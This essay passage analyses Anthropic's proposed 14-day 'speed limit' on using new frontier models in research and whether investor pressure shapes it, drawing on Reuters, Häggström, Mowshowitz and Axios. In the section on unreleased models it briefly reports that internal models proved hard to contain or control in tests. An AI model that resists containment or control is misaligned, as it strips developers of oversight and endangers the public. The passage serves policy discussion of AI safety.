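Amodei said Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. He proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap as a sign of pressure from investors to release models and keep up with competitors.

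Investors may have pushed for the shorter wait, but the story doesn't identify one who asked for it. Competition would explain it just as well. A legal requirement would delay every American lab, whereas a voluntary wait delays only Anthropic, so even a lab with no shareholders would have a reason to choose a shorter wait for itself. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and said the company might lengthen it.

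Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to become extremely dangerous, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real slowdown would be smaller in both cases because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

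In the second essay, Amodei accepts that Anthropic's strategy involves a conflict. The company wants to persuade other labs to copy its safety practices, and it has more influence when it is ahead, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages other labs to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers those practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the benefit of spreading them doesn't justify encouraging the race. Neither argument depends much on shareholders, since a founder who sincerely believed in this strategy would want to stay near the front whoever owned the company.

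### Models that employees don't want to release

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

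Many of these employees own shares or expect to, so they would probably lose money if their company stopped releasing better models. That makes their concern more believable. But the report doesn't specify how many employees are concerned, and those who are may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist.

One listed lab and one private lab had reached similar positions, which suggests that being publicly listed wasn't the main cause. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

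Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Shareholders would then lose the sales from those models. If customers wanted something better than the existing models, this would be a much larger loss than a six-week delay. The lab could still use the unreleased models to build their successors, so development might not slow down at all. At Anthropic, the 14-day wait would delay that use.
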